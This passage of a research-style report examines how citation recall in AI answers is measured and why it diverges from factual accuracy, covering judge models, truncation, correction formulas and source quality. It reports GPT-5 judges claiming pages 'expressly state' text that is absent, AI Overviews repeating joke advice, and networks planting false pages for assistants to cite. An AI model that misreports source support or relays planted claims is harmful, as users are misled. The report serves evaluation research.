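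On 20 DeepResearch Bench tasks, Hirsch and colleagues measured a citation recall of 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, then the three top-ranked open-source systems on the benchmark. The low scores had different causes. About 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors were statements that went beyond the material its agents had received, compared with about 11% of MS-Agent's. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited internal notes by number instead of web pages. A reader cannot follow such a citation, but the statement may still be true.

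### Long pages and missing text

Even when a page loads, the judge may receive only part of it. In the study by Onweller and colleagues, the model that judges relevance is given 5,000 characters of each page, or about 800 words.

Suppose page 1 is 20,000 characters long, with the evidence for s1 in its first paragraph and the evidence for s5 near the end. A judge who gets only the first 5,000 characters passes s1 and fails s5, so recall falls from 0.60 to 0.40. If the evidence were spread evenly over pages of this length, the judge would see a quarter of it, and a true score of 0.80 would be measured as 0.20. The drop in recall is probably smaller for main points, which writers tend to put first, and larger for details such as a number in a table.

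Cutting a page short can also raise the score, though this is probably less common. An article might open with a popular belief and refute it further down, or have a correction at the bottom. A judge who sees only the opening would then mark a statement as supported when the full page contradicts it.

Text extraction can similarly cause a statement to fail when the evidence is in a chart or a video. A program that keeps only text removes that evidence, even though a person looking at the page could use it to confirm the statement.

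### Existence, relevance and support

Onweller and colleagues separately scored three ways a citation can be good: the source exists, it is on the topic of the sentence, and it supports the facts in the sentence. They had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. A program then paired each sentence with its citations and tested whether each link worked, and judging models assessed topic and support.

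| Model | Working link (%) | On topic (%) | Supports the facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. The 11 frontier models all scored above 80% on relevance, but their support scores ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right subject therefore learns little about whether those pages support the report. The paper calls the score in the last column "factual accuracy".

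The support figures may be too low because the program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This rule can only raise recall, but it can lower the support figures, which leave out uncited sentences. For example, if a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end, and the cited page supports only the last sentence, the paragraph scores 1/4 for support. It would score 1/1 if the citation applied only to the last sentence.

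The paper gives a limit of 5,000 characters for the relevance judge but none for the support judge, so it is also unclear how much of each page the support judge read. If the same limit applied to both, it could explain part of the gap between the two scores, because the opening of a page usually shows its topic, while the relevant date or number may come later. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the support judge's verdicts by hand, but they would have missed this problem if they saw the same shortened text.

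Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more research leads to better citations. They limited two models to different numbers of tool calls, such as searches, and measured the share of citations that supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
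| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Support fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 points for Claude Opus 4.6, while working links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, in which models confuse facts from different sources when they have read too many. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many citations each row contains, and a report based on two tool calls may have very few. A model that searches more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support with a single page.

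A model that has read 100 pages has many more chances to attach a true statement to the wrong page, so the test does not show that the reports became less true.

Jeong (2026) gives an example of this mistake in *OpenBioRQ*, a collection of unsolved biomedical questions. A model wrote that a Covid vaccine had remained about 91% effective against symptomatic illness and cited a record in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. The record exists, but it is for an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The 91% figure was roughly correct, and the model named the right trial in its text. The citation passes a link check but fails a support check, so the statement counts as unsupported but true (*UT*).

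Jeong checked 4,863 citations from three models with freely available weights and found that about 0.7% pointed to records that did not exist. His first estimate was more than ten times higher because his program had counted temporary errors from an overloaded database as missing records.

A judging model then compared 4,649 of the real citations with the claims they were attached to. It rated 37.4% of the sources as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. (Another passage in the paper gives the partial share as 28.1% without explaining the difference.) Nearly the same set of citations could therefore score 99% if the sources only have to exist, 84% if partial support is enough, or 37% if only full support counts. With half credit for partial support, the score would be 61%.

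Before reaching these figures, Jeong had to correct another fault that lowered the support score. About 11% of the extracted claims were only fragments of references, which the judge had marked unsupported because they contained no claim to assess.

The judge read only titles and abstracts, so a claim could lose credit if its evidence was in the body of the paper. Jeong repeated the check with full texts for 149 citations and found no support for 16.1%, almost the same share as before. Most of the citations that seemed wrong from the abstracts probably were wrong. The result is weaker evidence about the partly supported claims, where a detail from the full text is most likely to change the verdict.

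### Judging from the title

Some evaluators don't open the source. In *InsightRAG*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare six systems that write surveys of scientific literature. They instruct their citation judge to use only the claim and the entry in the reference list, which they describe as usually a title, address or other metadata and not the full paper. The judge must not assume any support that the entry does not clearly imply.

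A paper's title can show its topic but rarely its findings. A sentence saying that researchers have studied how to generate dance videos could pass if checked only against a title, but one that correctly gives a method's error rate would almost certainly fail. Citation recall calculated this way is closer to a measure of relevance, and it favours systems that write general sentences resembling the titles they cite.

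By this measure, InsightRAG had a recall of 0.86 and a plain language model, with no survey-writing system, had 0.44. Lin and colleagues also had a model check 14 claim–citation pairs per system, from two of the ten topics, against the full papers. InsightRAG's citations supported 13 of the 14 claims (93%) and the plain language model's supported 11 (79%). The gap shrank from 41 points to 14, but the samples are small and the full-text check also counted partial support as a pass.

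In the same check, the support rate depended on how unreachable sources were counted. The researchers could not verify the reference for ten of the 84 pairs and counted these pairs as unsupported, which gave a support rate of 51/84, or 61%, across the six systems. Leaving the ten pairs out would have raised it to 51/74, or 69%.

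## Judging whether the page supports the statement

A judge can reach the wrong verdict even with the full text of the right page. Accepting an unsupported statement raises citation recall and rejecting a supported one lowers it, so the measured score depends on how often the judge makes each mistake.

### What the judge sees

TRUE, the entailment model in ALCE, is an 11-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on labeled text pairs. Its input is the statement and the titles and text of the cited passages, without the question or the rest of the answer. The people who checked its judgments for Gao and colleagues did see the question, so they could use it to work out who "he" was in a sentence.

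A prompted language model gets much the same material, along with written instructions. At TREC 2024, Thakur and colleagues suggested that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, consider whether it would be accurate to say "according to the citation" followed by the statement. It had to answer "full support", "partial support" or "no support" without explanation. The researchers gave it one passage at a time because it had done worse with several at once in informal trials. They did not show it the question.

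Sentences written for human readers can confuse such judges. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied citations in academic papers and found three common causes. A sentence may include the citing author's own remarks, which the source isn't meant to support. It may name the source by author and year, which the model may fail to match to the paper it has been given. Or it may combine several claims, and the model checks only some of them.

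He and colleagues therefore had one model rewrite each sentence and select relevant evidence from the cited paper before another model judged it. Compared with an earlier method that used the raw sentence and a conventional search, this raised F1, averaged over three possible verdicts, by 10% to 12% on average across 18 judging models. Most of the gain came from better evidence, and rewriting the sentence contributed much less. Even a competent judge may therefore give a poor verdict if the evidence is poorly selected.

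### How the judge's errors change the score

Let *R* be the citation recall that a perfect judge would measure. Let *t* be the share of supported statements that the actual judge accepts, and *f* the share of unsupported statements that it accepts. Supported statements make up *R* of the total, so they contribute *R* × *t* to the score. Unsupported statements make up 1 − *R* and contribute (1 − *R*) × *f*. Adding the two gives

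measured recall = *R* × *t* + (1 − *R*) × *f*

Suppose an answer has 100 statements and the cited pages support 60 of them. The judge accepts supported statements at a rate of *t* = 0.95 and unsupported ones at a rate of *f* = 0.30, so it accepts 57 of the 60 supported statements and 12 of the 40 unsupported ones. Measured recall is therefore 0.69, while true recall is 0.60.

This assumes that every statement has a citation. Statements without one fail automatically, so the judge can't wrongly accept them. If 20 of the 40 unsupported statements cited nothing, the judge would wrongly accept only 6 of the other 20, and measured recall would be 0.63.

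The same judge can also make the score too low. If all 100 statements were supported, it would accept 95 of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two kinds of error cancel out when

*R* = *f* / (*f* + 1 − *t*)

The measured score is too high when the true score is below this value and too low when it is above. For the judge in the example, the value is 0.30/0.35, or 0.86. Most recall figures in the published studies are lower, so a judge with these error rates would usually score systems too high.

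Judge errors also shrink the measured differences between systems. Measured recall can only range from *f* to *t*, here from 0.30 to 0.95, so a true difference of 20 points between two systems appears as 13.

Papers often report how often a judge agrees with people, but that figure doesn't show whether the judge accepts or rejects too many statements. Suppose people find that 60 of 100 statements are supported, for a recall of 0.60, and the judge agrees with them on 88 of the 100. Measured recall is 0.72 if all 12 errors are false acceptances and 0.48 if they are all false rejections.

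### Correcting the score

When *t* and *f* are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true recall:

*R* = (measured recall − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In the example this gives (0.69 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models used as judges.

Evaluators have to estimate *t* and *f* by having people label a sample of statements that the judge has also scored. The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 supported and 100 unsupported statements, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.67 for the example, even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of other statements.

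According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. The formula divides by *t* − *f*, so if the two rates are only 0.20 apart, a one-point error in the measured score becomes a five-point error in the corrected score.

The correction still works if the new answers have a different share of supported statements from the labelled sample, because *t* and *f* describe supported and unsupported statements separately. It fails if *t* or *f* changes from one system or subject to another. Several of the comparisons between human and model judges suggest that this happens often.

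### Early checks against people

Gao and colleagues checked ALCE's judge in 2023 by having people assess answers to a random sample of questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two judges will sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.698 for citation recall and 0.525 for citation precision. Even so, people and the entailment model gave ChatGPT similar average recall scores. On ambiguous factual questions, the scores were 74.7 from people and 75.3 from the model. On questions that needed longer explanations, they were 50.8 and 52.8.

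The averages were this close partly because errors cancelled out. The entailment model caught 82.3% of the sentences that people judged unsupported, and people agreed with 84.2% of its rejections. These figures and its overall accuracy of 85.1% imply that *t* was about 0.87 and *f* about 0.18. At those rates the errors cancel when true recall is 0.58, and recall in the human sample was about 0.55. The averages could therefore match even though the model misjudged about one sentence in seven.

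The same rates don't fit every system. Human raters gave Vicuna-13B, a small open model, a recall of only 13.4 on the explanatory questions. With *t* = 0.87 and *f* = 0.18, the entailment model should have given it about 27, but the actual score was 13.6. A likely reason is that Vicuna left many sentences uncited, and these failed without the entailment model checking them.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe SourceCheckup, an automated system for checking the sources in medical answers, in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, published in *Nature Communications*. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), compares the system's judge, an adapted version of GPT-4, with doctors on 284 pairs of statements and sources. The judge agreed with the doctors' consensus on 88.0% of the pairs, while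 the doctors agreed with one another on 85.2% on average. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) called the approach "surprisingly reliable".

The comparison is slightly unfair to the doctors, because a consensus is less erratic than one doctor's verdicts and so easier to agree with. If each doctor independently reaches the right verdict 92% of the time, two doctors would agree on about 85% of pairs, as in the study, but one doctor would agree with the majority of three others on about 90%. On this assumption, the judge performed about as well as a typical doctor, but perhaps a little worse.

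### People and GPT-4o at TREC

The TREC 2024 comparison was much larger. On 22 of its 36 topics, human judges labeled 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages from scratch, and their labels exactly matched GPT-4o's for 56% of the pairs. Overall, GPT-4o rated support higher than the judges did.

| Label | Human judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2,752 | 3,110 |
| Partial support | 1,652 | 2,421 |
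| No support | 2,338 | 1,211 |
| Pooled score, with half credit | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Thakur and colleagues report the counts but not the last row, which treats all the pairs as one long answer. The two judges differ by 11 points on the same sentences and passages. The biggest difference is in "no support", which GPT-4o chose about half as often as people did. In 15.1% of all pairs, it chose partial support where the human judge chose no support. It sometimes did this when a passage shared a sentence's theme but backed none of it.

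Because partial support earns half credit, this habit widens the gap between GPT-4o's score and the human judges' score. If only full support counts, GPT-4o's score is 0.46, just five points above the human judges' score. The published shares imply that, by this stricter standard, GPT-4o accepted about 75% of the sentences that people considered fully supported and 27% of the others. Kappa is about 0.47, well below the 0.698 in ALCE's check, though the questions and passages were different.

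The ranking of the submissions changed less than their scores. Thakur and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. It was above 0.79, so GPT-4o and the human judges agreed on the order of roughly nine pairs in ten. A judge with the same *t* and *f* for every system would preserve the true order exactly as long as *t* was larger than *f*, however wrong the scores were. (That holds if every sentence has a citation.)

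On the other 14 topics, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and exact agreement rose to 72%. Seeing the label may have helped some judges avoid oversights, but others may have just followed the model.

The human labels can be wrong. Thakur and colleagues asked an independent person to judge 537 of the pairs on which the first judge and GPT-4o had disagreed.

| Kappa with the independent judge | GPT-4o | First human judge |
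|---|---|---|
| First judge worked from scratch | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| First judge saw GPT-4o's label | 0.27 | 0.07 |

In the pairs judged from scratch, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first judge 31% of the time. All four kappas are low partly because the sample contained only disputed cases, so they are a poor measure of agreement in general. One extra person can't settle who was right, but the result makes it hard to attribute the whole 11-point difference to errors by GPT-4o.

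A second language model, Llama 3.1, also agreed with GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence, because both models labelled about half of the disputed pairs as partial support and may both tend to avoid the label "none". The independent person, by contrast, labelled half of them as full support.

Human judges also made mistakes. They overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. One judge found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Judges occasionally accepted a sentence that the passage did not support at all, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that they relied on what they already knew. This is an error in a support check, but it could improve the estimate of factual accuracy when the judge recognizes that a statement is true, because fewer true statements would then count as failures.

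The correction formula can't fix these mistakes because it adjusts a model's score to match the human labels. If the labelers were too strict, the corrected score will be too low.

Upadhyay and colleagues repeated the comparison at TREC 2025, using GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the automatic judge. They report a high rank correlation with the human assessors and call the model a reliable surrogate for them when ranking systems. The model's scores were again higher than the assessors'. Every submission that appears in both sets of results had higher recall when judged by the model, by about 0.13 on average.

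The increase ranged from 0.02 to 0.31. Human judgments gave two submissions almost the same recall, 0.48 and 0.49, but the model's judgments gave them 0.79 and 0.57. The first submission rose from 17th place to 6th as a result. No single pair of values for *t* and *f* can account for both results, so a correction based on one of these submissions would be wrong for the other. Such errors can occur even when the overall ranking is good, and they matter to anyone choosing between two particular systems.

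### Judges that fail on new data

In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein tested whether an automatic scorer that works on one set of answers also works on another. They compared eight scorers with human verdicts on support. Some were entailment models or similar trained checkers. Others measured only how closely a statement resembled its source, either by counting shared words or by comparing numerical representations of the two texts.

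Each scorer gives a statement a number, and an evaluator would normally choose a threshold above which statements pass. The study instead reported AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen supported statement scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Suppose three supported statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unsupported ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The supported statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a supported and an unsupported statement, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect scorer gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

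The table gives the results for four of the eight scorers. MiniCheck is a model built to check statements against documents, and BERTScore measures how similar words are in meaning.

| Dataset | Entailment model | MiniCheck | BERTScore | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
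| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

None of the eight scorers was close to the best on all of the first four datasets, which were the main test. The entailment model was the best on short claims but barely better than guessing on the long answers in LFQA. When a scorer is that close to guessing, *t* and *f* are nearly equal at most thresholds, so its scores there would be almost useless even after correction.

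Long answers alone don't explain the collapse, since the same model had the highest score on HAGRID, whose answers are also long. Long evidence may be the problem, because LFQA cites passages of about 320 words, while the evidence in HAGRID consists of short quotations. But letting the model read twice as much text didn't help on LFQA. The failure was also specific to this model, as an entailment model with different training scored 0.72 on LFQA.

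Choosing a scorer by its average performance did not solve the problem. When the researchers picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and used it on the fourth, its AUROC averaged 0.17 below that of the best available scorer. They recommend checking a scorer against human verdicts on the kind of answers it will score.

A prompted language model, Claude Opus 4.8, was steadier, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main datasets, but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of the sampled statements. In a separate test on 160 statements, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but less well with people (about 0.47). When a second model confirms the first, their agreement may therefore reflect a shared bias.

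### The right case but the wrong page

It is odd that BERTScore, which only measures resemblance, did best on LFQA. Perhaps many of the unsupported statements in that dataset look quite unlike their sources. Errors are harder to catch when the cited page is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim. Verma (2026) tested language models on this problem in *Is this Citation on Point?*.

Verma took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them by replacing the cited case with one from an unrelated document, replacing it with another case cited nearby, or changing only the page number. The models received the paragraph with the citation marked, along with the text it pointed to, and had to say whether the citation was on point. The table shows how often five of the 14 model configurations accepted citations in court opinions.

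| Model | Original citation (%) | Unrelated case (%) | Case cited nearby (%) | Wrong page of the right case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.4 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 86.9 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.9 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0 | 0.3 | 11.5 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.1 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 39.4 |

The first column is *t*, and the other three are values of *f* for different kinds of error. GPT-5's *f* rises from less than 1% to 44.5% as the wrong text gets closer to the right subject. Suppose GPT-5 scored an answer with a true recall of 0.60. The measured recall would be 0.53 if the unsupported statements all cited unrelated documents, but 0.71 if they all cited closely related wrong pages like these. An evaluator who had estimated *f* from obviously wrong citations would therefore correct far too little for the unsupported statements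 that GPT-5 accepted.

GPT-5's explanations are a poor substitute for reading the page, because they sometimes describe support that isn't there. One citation was originally to page 364 of a ruling about a securities doctrine that requires courts to read statements in context. Verma changed the page to 371, which discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a sentence about context that does not appear on page 371. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, its explanation said that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that isn't there.

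An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors. Most of the altered paragraphs quoted the case directly, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quotation was missing from the cited page.

A few of the altered citations may still have been relevant by chance. Three legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time. The true values of *f* may therefore be somewhat lower than those in the table.

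Changing a page number also doesn't change the legal claim. If the claim was true, a judge that accepts it is wrong about support but has not accepted a false statement. Where most citation errors are misplaced links of this kind, a lenient judge could bring measured recall closer to factual accuracy. But nothing in Verma's results suggests that the models could tell a true claim with a misplaced citation from a false claim on the same subject. The models accepted pages because the topic matched, and a false claim can match the topic just as well.

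Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for any quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just for being on the right topic. GPT-5 then accepted 31.2% of the wrong pages in court opinions instead of 44.5%, but it also accepted fewer of the original citations, 83.1% instead of 88.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected so many more of both that it became worse at telling them apart. Its acceptance rate fell from 40.8% to 22.1% for wrong pages and from 88.1% to 63.6% for original citations. For an answer with a true recall of 0.60 whose only errors were near misses, the stricter prompt would have lowered Gemini's measured recall from 0.69 to 0.47.

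## When the cited source is false, outdated or unsuitable

Even a judge who makes no mistakes will pass a false statement if the cited page contains the same error. Such statements belong to *SF*, the supported but false group. Let *e* be the share of supported statements on which the cited sources are wrong. Then *SF* = *R* × *e*, and if every statement has support, so that *R* = 1,

*A* = 1 − *e*

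If an answer makes 20 statements, all supported by their cited sources, but the sources are wrong about three of them, its citation recall is 1 and its factual accuracy is 0.85. A fully supported answer is only as accurate as its sources are on the points it takes from them, and a citation check doesn't measure that.

### Jokes, old facts and retracted papers

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it had begun to show above search results, advised a user whose cheese kept sliding off the pizza to mix non-toxic glue into the sauce. The advice came from a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. Another overview recommended eating at least one small rock a day, an idea from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, later explained that a geological software company had republished the satire on its website and that hardly any other page dealt with the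 question.

Both mistakes are old, but they show that a claim taken from a joke could pass a support check. Most judges would agree that the page supports the claim that people should eat a small rock every day. A reader who opened the Reddit thread would probably have recognized the joke, but the rock advice was harder to dismiss because it was on the website of a company that works in geology.

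A page that was correct when written can also be outdated by the time a system cites it. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson et al., 2026) studied Evrópuvefur, an Icelandic service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. Its archive consists of expert articles from 2011 to 2013, when Iceland was negotiating to join. Iceland suspended the talks in 2013, so an answer in 2026 that took "Iceland is negotiating" from a 2012 article would be false. Reviewers flagged at least one cited article as outdated in 16 of the 262 archive-based answers they checked, although editors had approved every article before publication.

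The "according to" test should catch some of these errors, because it takes into account when a statement was made, and a 2012 article can't show what Iceland is doing in 2026. But the judge has to know when the page was written. ALCE's entailment model receives only a passage's title and text, so it would miss the problem unless one of them included the date.

Retracted papers are harder to spot because their text stays the same after the journal withdraws them. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* described a test in which Weikuan Gu and his team at the University of Tennessee asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The sample is tiny, but any judge who reads an unmarked copy of a retracted paper will find that it supports the statement, as it did before the retraction.

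### Pages written for AI systems

Some people publish false pages for AI systems to find. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal web page in 2026 and saw well-known AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day.

The best-known large attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages and have few human visitors. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Of 450 answers, 56 linked directly to the network's stories. NewsGuard chose questions about claims the network was spreading, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues ran a smaller audit later that year and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked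 sites, often with a warning. They attributed this more to a lack of reliable pages on those subjects than to deliberate manipulation.

That explanation also fits the rock advice. Systems seem most likely to cite a bad page when few good pages answer the question, which is also when readers are least likely to notice.

### Many pages with one origin

An answer may cite several pages for one statement, and readers may take this as confirmation. Whether the pages confirm the statement depends on where they got their information.

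In 2008 an American student jokingly added an invented nickname for the coati, "Brazilian aardvark", to its Wikipedia entry. Newspapers and a university press book later used the name, and the entry then cited a newspaper article as its source. An answer could then have cited an encyclopedia, a newspaper and a book for the nickname, even though all three uses originated with the student's edit.

Bayes' rule shows how much the extra citations are worth. It says that

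odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1, and a page on the subject is four times as likely to contain the claim if it is true. One page raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Three pages whose authors worked independently raise them to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of 0.98.

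If the second and third pages were instead copied from the first without checking, they would contain the claim whether or not it was true. Their likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the probability would stay at 0.80. If the copiers checked enough that they would have dropped some false claims, the probability would be between 0.80 and 0.98.

Citation scores are the same in both cases. Each of the three copies supports the statement by itself, so recall is 1 and each copy counts in full toward precision under both Liu and colleagues' rule and ALCE's.

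AI-written pages probably make this more common. According to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), about 16% of the sources that AI search engines cited on politics, health and the environment appeared to be AI-generated. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how pages get into AI answers, notes that the estimate is based on one detector and 19,154 pages, and that 27.1% of the addresses yielded no text to classify. An AI-written page may be accurate, but if it only summarizes other pages, perhaps including ones the answer already cites, it adds no new evidence.

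### The "Verified Misguidance" study

Evaluators can rate the quality of a source separately from whether it supports the claim, as Rashkin and her co-authors suggested when they left source quality out of their test. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 3,996 cited pages on eight qualities, including accuracy, freshness and authority. The largest study to combine source ratings with a support check is *Verified Misguidance* (May 2026), in which Seo, Jeong and colleagues argue that the same kind of page can be a good source on one subject and a bad one on another.

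The researchers took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities on subjects such as medicine, law, cooking and programming. They chose communities in which answering takes expertise and companies have a reason to influence the answers. Ten models from five companies answered every question between 26 March and 9 April 2026, producing 112,000 answers and about 1.27 million citations. The researchers fetched the cited pages, removed citations they could not assess, and released the remaining 761,495 as a dataset called CiteTrace.

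A judging model, gpt-4o-mini, labelled each one, and each citation received three scores from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

| Score | What it assesses | Failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether the page's purpose, such as informing or selling, fits what the user wants | 5.1 |
| Suitability | Whether this type of source is credible on this subject | 27.1 |
| Fidelity | Whether the page contains what the answer takes from it | 30.6 |

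The judging model identifies only the subject and type of the page, and a fixed grid of ten subjects and six types then determines the suitability score. For medicine, official bodies and research papers get 5, news gets 3, companies get 2, and forums and personal blogs get 1. For programming, forums get 5 because programmers rely on sites such as Stack Overflow. Panels of ten specialists per subject rated the cells independently, and their ratings were close to the grid's. Suitability failures were more common in medicine, law and finance (38.3%) than in other subjects (21.1%).

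In Seo and colleagues' fidelity test, the judge could not find the main claim on the cited page for 24.5% of citations and found only related material for another 6.1%. Their summary misleadingly says that these 30.6% of citations distort their sources. Most real distortions count as passes. The judge gave a 4 to the 7.1% of citations that overstated the source and a 3 to the 1.1% that contradicted it. Only 61.2% of citations had full support, and this figure is the closest to citation accuracy as other studies define it.

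### What a support check would miss

The most important figure for interpreting citation recall is that 19.8% of all citations failed on suitability alone. The page was the wrong type of source for the subject, but it contained the claim and suited the user's purpose, so a support check with the same threshold would accept the citation. (A stricter check would reject a few of them for overstating or contradicting the page.)

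On fidelity, 30.6% of citations failed the support check and 69.4% passed. At least 19.8% of all citations passed but came from unsuitable sources. That is 29% of those that passed, compared with 27.1% of citations overall, so citations that passed the support check were no more likely to come from a suitable source.

A much smaller experiment suggests the same thing. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a small model write research summaries from either the papers a human author had cited on the subject or papers found by a search. When the model could read 1,500 characters of each paper, the share of supported claims was 0.580 with the human author's sources and 0.581 with the search results. With 400 characters, the share was higher with the search results, at 0.446 against 0.367. A second automatic judge's scores at 1,500 characters were further apart, but the support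 score did not reward the better choice of sources.

### The contrast between gpt-5 and claude-haiku

Models that did well on fidelity in Seo and colleagues' study tended to do badly on suitability. The table shows five of the ten.

| Model | Fidelity failures (%) | Suitability failures (%) | Official sources (%) | Blogs and social media (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-haiku | 12.3 | 30.1 | 12.8 | 31.8 |
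| gemini-3-flash | 30.0 | 33.5 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| sonar (Perplexity) | 34.1 | 30.0 | 15.8 | 33.7 |
| gpt-5 | 42.3 | 8.0 | 41.8 | 5.3 |
| gpt-5-mini | 44.9 | 14.3 | 31.2 | 13.0 |

On a support check, claude-haiku would rank well above gpt-5, but gpt-5 would rank higher on the kinds of sources it cites. Models from the same company had similar profiles, which Seo and colleagues take as a sign that the company's search system matters more than the model.

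The suitability column is probably more reliable than the fidelity results. To test fidelity, the researchers had to extract the part of each answer that relied on a source. For OpenAI's models, they took the two sentences before each citation mark. For Claude, they took the "cited_text" field from the search tool's output. But Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation defines this field as up to 150 characters of the cited content, so it contains the page's words rather than Claude's. The judge may therefore have been comparing Claude's cited pages with their own text, which would explain the low failure rate. In one of the paper's examples, the sentence attributed to claude-haiku is almost identical to a sentence on the cited page.

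The figure for gpt-5 may be too high. Seo and colleagues illustrate its failures with an answer about Covid, which said that if only death counts as significant illness, about 99.4% of infected people had none. It cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the judge called the claim fabricated because "99.4%" is not on the page. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which means about 0.6% of infections were fatal and 99.4% were not. The claim follows from the source by simple arithmetic, as George Harrison's age followed from his date of birth, so the page supports it under Rashkin and colleagues' definition.

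These problems don't explain the whole pattern. The researchers processed the answers of the two Perplexity models in the same way, and the models had nearly the same suitability but fidelity failure rates of 34.1% and 18.0%. But the size of the gap between claude-haiku and gpt-5 is doubtful.

### How far to trust the percentages

The researchers fetched only 58.3% of the different web addresses, which covered 63.2% of the citations. They call their failure rates lower bounds because the pages that failed to load were disproportionately forums, blogs and social media. This is only partly right, since many of the other missing pages were PDFs, often from official bodies or research journals, and losing those makes sources look worse. The suitability failure rate would have been 16% if all the unscored citations had been suitable and 56% if none had been. The true rate is probably nearer the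 middle of that range than either end, but we can't tell from the study whether it is above or below the measured 27.1%.

All the labels also come from one small judging model released in 2024. Its labels agreed well with people's on 200 fidelity samples (kappa 0.86). But those samples included only 14 ordinary cases per model, plus 60 chosen to cover rare errors, so they couldn't show whether the judge treated all ten models equally.

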